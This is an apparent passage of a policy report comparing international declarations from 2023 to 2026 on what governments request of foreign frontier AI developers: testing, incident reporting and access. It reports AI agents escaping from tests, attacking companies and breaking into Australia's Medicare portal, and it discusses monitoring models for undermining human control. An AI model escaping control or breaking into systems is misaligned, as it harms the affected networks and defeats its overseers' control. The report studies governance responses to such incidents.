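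*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the current project that comes closest to dealing with this. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine human control, whether the models do so in tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. Reassuring findings would make a clean test result more convincing, because they would not depend only on how the model behaved during testing. But they would apply only to the models that OpenAI let Apollo examine. If the company in the example retrained its agent a month later, Norway would need a new fingerprint and probably a new test.

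## What governments asked of foreign developers from 2023 to August 2026

Norway's list of evidence in that example goes well beyond anything governments jointly requested between November 2023 and August 2026. In that period, governments held four summits and a first UN dialogue on AI, and the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, regularly discussed it. The table separates their requests about safety from those for access and growth.

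| Text | Who supported it | Safety information or testing | Access, capacity or growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Developers should be open about how they manage dangerous abilities | Help for developing countries |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Home governments should promote outside evaluation | AI resources for small firms and researchers |
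| Paris declaration, February 2025 | 61 signatories | No specific request | Open and inclusive development |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None | Affordable access, skills and infrastructure |
| G7 growth statement, Evian, June 2026 | G7 leaders, with Egypt, Kenya and South Korea | Cyber officials should share information with one another | Finance ministers should discuss AI's opportunities and risks |
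| Geneva co-chairs' summary, July 2026 | The two chairs of the UN dialogue | None among the four areas of agreement | Computing power, skills and investment |

### Bletchley and Seoul

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, encouraged "all relevant actors" to be transparent about their plans to measure and limit dangerous abilities. The United States and China both signed. The wording was mild enough that a developer could claim to have complied by publishing a page of general intentions.

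A smaller group discussed testing on the summit's second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it consisted of ten countries, the EU and ten companies or laboratories, and did not include China. Its members agreed on the importance of bringing together governments and the developers "within their countries". Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of four leading developers had not yet given even the British hosts the agreed access to models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

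The most specific request for testing came the following month. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers recognised their growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions". This gave the United States a role in testing OpenAI's models. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also signed, but they had no frontier developers, so the clause gave them no models to test and no claim on the countries that had such developers.

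The ministers recognised the risk of loss of control, in which a model might evade human oversight or copy itself without permission, and they planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris, but the Paris declaration set no thresholds. China did not sign the ministerial statement, although its officials joined the discussions in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

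The AI Seoul Summit (2024) also led to the network of safety institutes. There, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The institutes met in San Francisco later that year, according to KEI, a Washington think tank on Korea. Kenya was the only African member. The governments were asking one another to cooperate, and they gave the network no power to make a developer hand over a model. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

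### How far companies kept the Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers issued their statement, the UK government announced that 16 companies had made safety commitments. They included Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The companies promised to be open about their approach to safety, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. More companies joined later, bringing the total to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

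By the end of 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them among the 20 that had promised at Seoul to publish one. None of the 12 was Chinese. This is a serious gap for an exposed state, because Chinese companies' signatures were the main addition Seoul made to earlier promises by American companies.

A developer can also publish a framework and then be slow to report on a particular model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping its promises. Such a delay matters to foreign governments because their citizens start using the model before its safety documentation is available.

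The pledge not to build a model that is too dangerous is much harder to check. Each company sets its own threshold for unacceptable risk and judges whether its safeguards keep a model below it. A company that never stops a project may have managed its risks well, or it may have set its threshold too high. To tell the difference, outsiders would need the kind of access that the embedded evaluators began to get in late 2026.

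Even full compliance would have left Norway with little confidential information, because the companies agreed to share details they could not publish with trusted parties such as their home governments, where appropriate. They did not promise to warn the victims of an accident, so OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare break-in was not a clear breach. Governments had little means of enforcing the pledges, which national leaders merely noted in their own Seoul Declaration.

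### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7's Hiroshima process, which Japan began in 2023, produced the clearest standing request for developers in any country to share safety information. The process first produced a voluntary code of conduct. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, added a reporting framework in which companies answer questions about how they identify risks, test their models and protect them from theft. The OECD publishes the answers, so a government with no AI institute and no influence in Washington can read them.

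Companies choose whether to answer the OECD's questionnaire, and the OECD does not check their answers. The questionnaire also covers only a company's general practices. An Australian official could learn from the answers that OpenAI monitors its agents, for example, but not that one of them had broken into an Australian website.

In May 2026, G7 digital ministers praised a revised version of the framework and said that many more companies were taking part (G7, 2026). Less than three weeks later, the G7 leaders left the Hiroshima process out of their own texts (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

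### The turn towards growth

Governments changed their emphasis in February 2025. At the Paris summit, 61 signatories, including China, India and the African Union, endorsed a declaration on safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States and Britain refused to sign. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Britain said the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security. France announced €109 billion of investment in AI at the summit.

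That June, under Canada's presidency, the G7 leaders called for more "innovation and adoption" of secure and trustworthy AI. In August the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The panel's 40 experts assess existing research but cannot require a company to share its own research. In their first report, in July 2026, they warned that by the time evidence of a risk is clear it may be too late to act. But the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its work.

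The change was complete by the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, where the signatories of the summit's declaration did not ask any developer to disclose or test anything. They recognised the importance of security and of industry-led measures, and they wanted affordable access to AI, better skills and more efficient infrastructure. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not mention "safety". Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported a $200 billion boost for India.

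Norway did not sign at Bletchley or Seoul but signed in New Delhi, as did Fiji, the Maldives and Seychelles. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the total at 91 countries and organisations. The larger membership probably explains part of the change, since governments whose citizens lack reliable internet have more urgent problems than how a model behaves in a laboratory in California. The new American administration explains another part, since it would not sign the Paris text but signed the New Delhi one, which set even lighter expectations for American companies.

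This makes it hard to say how much non-leading states had lost interest in safety. A joint text contains only what every signatory will accept, so a government that wanted mandatory testing would have had to choose between a stronger declaration and the signatures of the two countries that mattered most. Some governments kept working on safety elsewhere. During the same period, the EU wrote binding rules for frontier models and the institutes continued their joint tests.

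### Access becomes the urgent request

Access was the urgent subject when the G7 leaders met at Evian in June 2026, because the US government had just barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. France's AI and Digital Council, in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), called the order a "wake-up call" about Europe's dependence on foreign technology. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that letting Europeans use the best models was in America's interest too, though she also praised the US government for making companies release them responsibly, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

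Besides pleading for access, Macron wanted the G7 countries to regulate advanced AI together. Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a more specific request. He told the leaders that the world needed an international forum to set accepted standards for testing and analyze risks impartially (Newsday, 2026).

The G7 leaders did much less in their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which has one paragraph on frontier AI. They asked their own finance ministers and central bankers to discuss its opportunities and risks, and their own cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, writes that the leaders also agreed on "impartial evaluations" of AI models. That phrase is not in the growth statement, and Bitter does not say who would carry out the evaluations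 or whether developers would have to cooperate.

The G7 leaders issued the statement on 17 June. The next day, US time, OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. Australia is not in the G7, but the statement did not entitle even members to hear about such an incident from the company.

### What governments wanted in Geneva

The UN dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 of them. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, said in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that AI is "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. It wanted a framework that shares AI's benefits, and objected to a handful of large economies deciding how to govern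 the technology.

Many governments seem to have had similar priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the meeting, only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs found broad agreement on AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights, child protection and the need to cooperate. None of these points is a request that a developer share test results.

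Capacity-building can also support safety, since trained engineers could act on a warning as well as help hospitals to use AI. But more computing power would not show a government what a foreign company was testing, so a government that obtained everything it asked for in Geneva could still learn of an accident after other governments did.

The two leading states were also offering partnerships that summer. Tanner and colleagues report that 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI, and that 29 signed an agreement to establish a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization. A country that hoped for chips from one leading state or training from the other had some reason not to start by requesting incident records from that state's companies.

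### What individual countries demanded

South Korea made the firmest demand outside Europe. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks, maintain a system for responding to safety incidents and report the results to the government. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea. The law also covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. A lawyer might argue that this includes a foreign test that damages a Korean network, but the argument is untried. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

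In February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had banned the ChatGPT account of the killer in a British Columbia mass shooting months before the attack, without telling the police. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company to Ottawa, and OpenAI promised to refer more cases and to set up a direct contact with Canadian police. The case concerned misuse, not loss of control, but it shows that a government can get a foreign developer to change its reporting practices without a treaty. However, the deaths of Canadian citizens and a public scandal supported Canada's demand, and a country that is only exposed to a risk lacks that support.

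Australia proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in September 2024 but dropped the idea in December 2025 in favour of existing laws and a new safety institute. The Medicare break-in came about six months later. Under Japan's 2025 AI law, companies are expected to cooperate with the government, but the law contains no penalties.

Other demands were more general. Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026) reports that at the New Delhi summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for transparent "glass-box" safety rules, and Brazil warned of AI's dual nature. Modi's phrase could have supported a request for disclosure, but the declaration his government negotiated did not ask for disclosure. GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era* reports that Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, spoke in Geneva of practical guidelines, updated laws and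 technical standards. African governments mostly sought investment, and at a summit in Kigali in April 2025 they proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent.

### Exposure without a claim of right

None of the texts from Bletchley, Seoul, New Delhi or Evian contains a claim that a country may demand information on the grounds that another country's AI puts it at risk. The Bletchley signatories called many AI risks "inherently international in nature", which could have supported such a claim, but they concluded only that international cooperation was the best way to deal with those risks. China and the United States could accept this without any obligation to answer other countries' requests for information.

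A description of the Geneva dialogue carried by IT-Online comes closer. It says that the countries "most exposed to AI's consequences" have had the least say in designing the rules, and promises that developing countries will take part "with full standing to shape outcomes". This resembles the weaker form of the all-affected principle. The promised standing is only a seat in a UN meeting, where developing countries could question the American delegation but OpenAI would not have to answer them.

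## What governments have asked since September 2026

On 21 September 2026, eleven weeks after the Geneva dialogue, the leaders of Finland and Norway published the first of three international appeals about frontier AI. By then the public knew that AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked Hugging Face and other companies. The second appeal came from a meeting in Paris on 9 November, and the third from a UN summit in Barbados two weeks later.

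### The Call for Control

The Finnish and Norwegian text, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, fits on one page. In the version from the President of the Republic of Finland, the signatories make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and outside evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
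3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model's abilities cross certain thresholds.

"Mandatory" is an odd word in a request to companies, because a company can only bind itself. A law could bind them all, but the signatories do not ask the United States or China to pass one. They also do not ask the state of origin to make companies report accidents to it, although Washington cannot share reports it has not received.

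Even so, the Call goes further than the Seoul ministerial statement, because it also covers models developed outside the signatories' jurisdictions. By signing it, Kenya's president, William Ruto, was asking for tests of American and Chinese models.

The third request comes closest to consultation. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, Anews reports, but Hindustan Times notes that the Call creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. Someone would also have to notice when a model crossed a threshold, and outsiders might not know if the developer was using the model only internally. The Call does not mention internal use, and a developer could take its request for tests before "deployment" to mean before a sale.

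### What the Security Council heard

Two days later, scientists and company leaders briefed the UN Security Council, and some asked for more than the Call did. Xinhua reports that Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. This rule would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Häggström wants, and would apply before the model was built. But it would do little to help a foreign government if OpenAI judged its own evidence.

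Altman also wanted secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could share news of threats, so that a warning could go straight to a hospital in Oslo, for example. The reporting system Amodei supported would cover incidents that matter to global security, which would probably exclude a leak of Medicare statistics. He suggested that countries also make narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban is easier to negotiate because no government openly defends these weapons, but it deals with misuse, not loss of control.

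Delangue, whose company was hit in the July attack, said the biggest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including the gap between a few countries and the rest. Exposed states make much the same complaint. Delangue proposed wider use of open-source AI, which would give Kenya better defensive tools but would also spread copies of models that nobody could withdraw.

### The Paris declaration

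The French presidency published the Paris text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), while the Dutch government calls it a declaration. Unlike the Call for Control, it was also signed by companies, so it contains promises as well as requests, though some of the promises are much firmer than others.

The firmest commitment for internal models is to shutdown mechanisms, which the copy on Government.nl limits to operations within the developers' control. This covers an agent like the one that broke into Medicare's portal as long as it is running on the developer's own machines, but not an agent that has copied itself to rented servers abroad, the case other countries fear most.

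The signatories also commit to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" throughout a model's life. The commitment does not specify which countries' authorities count. For OpenAI, the obvious ones are American, and the US government has set few binding standards. But Norway could recognise a standard for sealed test systems and ask OpenAI to meet it everywhere. OpenAI would probably refuse to let Norway regulate its California offices, but it would then have to explain which authority it had meant.

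The wording on incidents is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and warning signs of serious harm. They mention sharing between companies and government, between governments, and between AI companies. If another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian website and the company told only Washington, Australia could complain that this was against the spirit of the declaration, but it would struggle to identify a broken promise. The text also sets no deadline, so another 83-day delay would not clearly breach it.

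In one clause, policymakers recognise that legal frameworks should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". The clause is meant to protect the people affected and to give AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development". These aims can conflict, since a low cap on compensation would give a developer certainty but leave a Norwegian hospital with most of its losses. Still, none of the joint texts from Bletchley to Evian had raised cross-border liability, and the clause gives Norway a reason to put it on the agenda.

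Governments also commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees. An engineer in San Francisco could use one to tell the French authorities about a dangerous internal model. France could protect her identity, but if her American employer identified her anyway, French law would not stop the company from firing her.

### The Bridgetown call

The UN and Barbados held their summit in Bridgetown on 23 November. About 150 participants were due to attend in person or online, and military uses of AI were not on the agenda, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The organisers did not plan to negotiate a text. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, said beforehand that the framework Guterres wanted was something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not a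 treaty or regulation.

At the close, Guterres announced a call for UN members to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which carries the UN's own report, lists its proposed contents, including common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot put these into practice alone. Guterres himself went further and asked governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. He leaves office at the end of December, before that year is up, but plans to urge his successor to pay special attention to control of AI.

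The summit also issued a Bridgetown Call to Action, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed regional pools of processors to give every country a basic level of computing power. They also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The initiative appears to be the Call for Control, because Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded that call.

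Guterres went usefully beyond the other two texts by asking for more openness about near misses as well as serious incidents. The nuclear notification treaty does not cover near misses. For AI, reports of near misses may be the most valuable, because when an agent almost escapes from a test, other developers can learn what to fix before anyone is hurt.

| | Call for Control | Paris declaration | Bridgetown call |
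|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Companies, governments, regional organisations and UN members | The signatories themselves, including developers | UN members |
| Strongest and weakest verbs | "Call for"; "explore" for a new institution | "Commit" for disclosure and shutdown; "recognize" for incidents and damage | "Begin discussions" |
| Pre-release testing | Yes, and "mandatory" | Outside evaluation "where appropriate", with no required test before release | Common approaches to testing |
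| Internal use | Not mentioned | Yes, for shutdown | Absent from the UN's summary |
| Incident reporting | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Timely sharing, with no deadline | Basic transparency; Guterres adds near misses |
| Verification | By a possible new institution | By independent evaluators | Independent evaluation and oversight |
| Cross-border damage | Not mentioned | Laws should clarify who is responsible | Absent from the UN's summary |

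### Who signed, and when

News reports give different numbers of signatories, partly because governments kept joining. On 22 September the Dutch government published the Call for Control with one more signatory than the Finnish version had the day before (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had still not signed.

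| Text | Date of count (2026) | Governments | Companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | 21 September | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | None | President of the Republic of Finland |
| Call for Control | 22 September | 21 countries and the Commission | None | Stanciuc |
| Call for Control | 20 November | 32 countries and the Commission | None | Global Issues |
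| Paris declaration | 10 November | 6 countries | 10 | Stanciuc |
| Paris declaration | 10 November | 9 countries | 9 | Government.nl |
| Paris declaration | 20 November | 17 countries | 10 | Global Issues |
| Paris declaration | 23 November | 18 leaders | 11 "AI leaders" | Macron, in allAfrica |

The first list for the Call has 22 names but only 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and another signatory heads the European Commission. Macron also counted leaders, so the 18 he cited may not represent 18 countries. The two counts for Paris on 10 November differ because the Dutch list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and leaves out one company, Sakana AI.

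The thirty-two countries are about a sixth of the UN's members. Fewer governments signed the Paris declaration, but they include more of the states that matter to developers, namely Britain, France and Japan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed it. The United States and China, which have the most power over frontier developers, had joined neither text.

### The replies from Washington, Beijing and the companies

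The US government did not sign the declaration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, Stanciuc reports, and Washington was due to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown. Bessent's presence suggests that Washington wanted to know what its companies were promising, not that it supported the declaration. In September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

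China also did not join either text, though Chinese experts were expected in Bridgetown. The two leading states seemed more willing to discuss safety with each other. Senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Such talks could make everyone safer, but other countries would have to rely on the two governments to share what they learned.

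OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in Paris, while Google and Meta did not, although both had signed Trump's voluntary accord in September. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, warned the Bridgetown summit by video that safety work was in some respects failing to keep up with AI. He also wanted AI to spread faster, especially in the Global South. Microsoft would profit from that because it sells AI, but many of the governments at the summit wanted this too.

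### Two criticisms

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks the Call for Control would waste time because a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says that society is losing control of companies, not of a technology, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the US government to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to make developers liable. He argues that the irresponsible behaviour would soon stop if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

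Spielkamp is right that governments need not wait for a new institution, but the Call's first two requests don't depend on one either, so a government could support both the Call and faster enforcement. His own plan also has gaps. The EU's AI law may not cover a model that a company uses only in California, and American prosecutors would need the support of an administration that opposes most regulation. Hacking laws usually punish people who break in deliberately, and intent is hard to prove when an AI agent breaks in during a test. The threat of prison might even make exposed states less safe. Australia learned of the Medicare break-in only because OpenAI reported it, and an executive who expected to be arrested might have kept quiet. A law could reduce this problem by punishing concealment much more severely than the accident.

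CeSIA, the French safety group, reasonably objects that the Paris declaration is too weak. Stanciuc notes that the text contains no shared limits on risk, although ministers at Seoul had planned to work on them. Without such limits, a developer can disclose that its model is dangerous and still release it without breaking any commitment it made in Paris.

Macron might reply to such doubts that he obtained commitments on evaluation, alerts and responsibility from companies that no foreign government could have forced to sign. His proposed condition for market access would penalize companies that refused to sign, but not signatories that broke their commitments.

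### Whether the governments claimed a right

None of the three texts asserts a legal right to information. The Call says that countries and companies must develop and use AI in line with international law, but it does not cite a specific rule, such as the no-harm rule. It asks UN members to explore a new institution, but does not ask the United States for the notice of risky training runs that the 2001 articles would require.

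This restraint could affect a later legal case, because customary law depends partly on what states believe they owe one another. An American lawyer could argue that governments would not ask for voluntary reporting if they thought they were entitled to it. Norway could answer that a state does not give up a right by making a polite request, and that politicians avoid legal language when they want more signatures. Norway's answer is reasonable, but the texts contain little that would help prove the right exists.

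Some leaders cited exposure as a reason. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because AI's risks cross borders, so safeguards need international cooperation. Gill was more explicit. He said that a couple of places may develop the models, but "the risk can travel anywhere", including to countries without the capacity to deal with it. He concluded that those countries need help building that capacity, but did not say that the places that develop the models owe them an answer.

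Mottley came closest to claiming a right. When asked whether a frontier laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, she said yes. She was speaking for herself, and the UN's summary of the summit's call does not mention compensation.

All three texts request incident reports and independent evaluation. The Call also proposes exploring consultation and international verification, but nobody asks for a veto over another country's project. These requests are much more specific than those in the New Delhi declaration, which came seven months before the Call. Most are for voluntary help, even where the word "mandatory" appears.

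### Plans for 2027

British prime minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety under Britain's presidency. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that it should rest on four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
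- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second guardrail would be the most useful to exposed states, provided that "governments" includes foreign ones. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute told him in a letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Independent experts could therefore confirm that a developer had followed its safety procedures without knowing whether those procedures were good enough.

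The G20's one big advantage over the earlier appeals is that the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so either could block the compact or weaken it until it required very little. Norway and Barbados are not members, and may have a better chance to speak at the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley, due in Geneva in 2027.

The leaders' meeting in Manchester is scheduled for 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. That is just after Guterres's one-year deadline expires, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act.

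Britain could do more at home in the meantime. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in British regulation, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models, independent verification, mandatory incident reporting and controls on internal deployment. Burnham is asking the G20 for several things that British law does not yet require. A British law would apply directly to Google DeepMind's work in London and give other countries an example to copy. But the government intends to seek an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If Trump rejects the compact, Britain could reach the end of 2027 with neither an international agreement nor a dedicated AI law.
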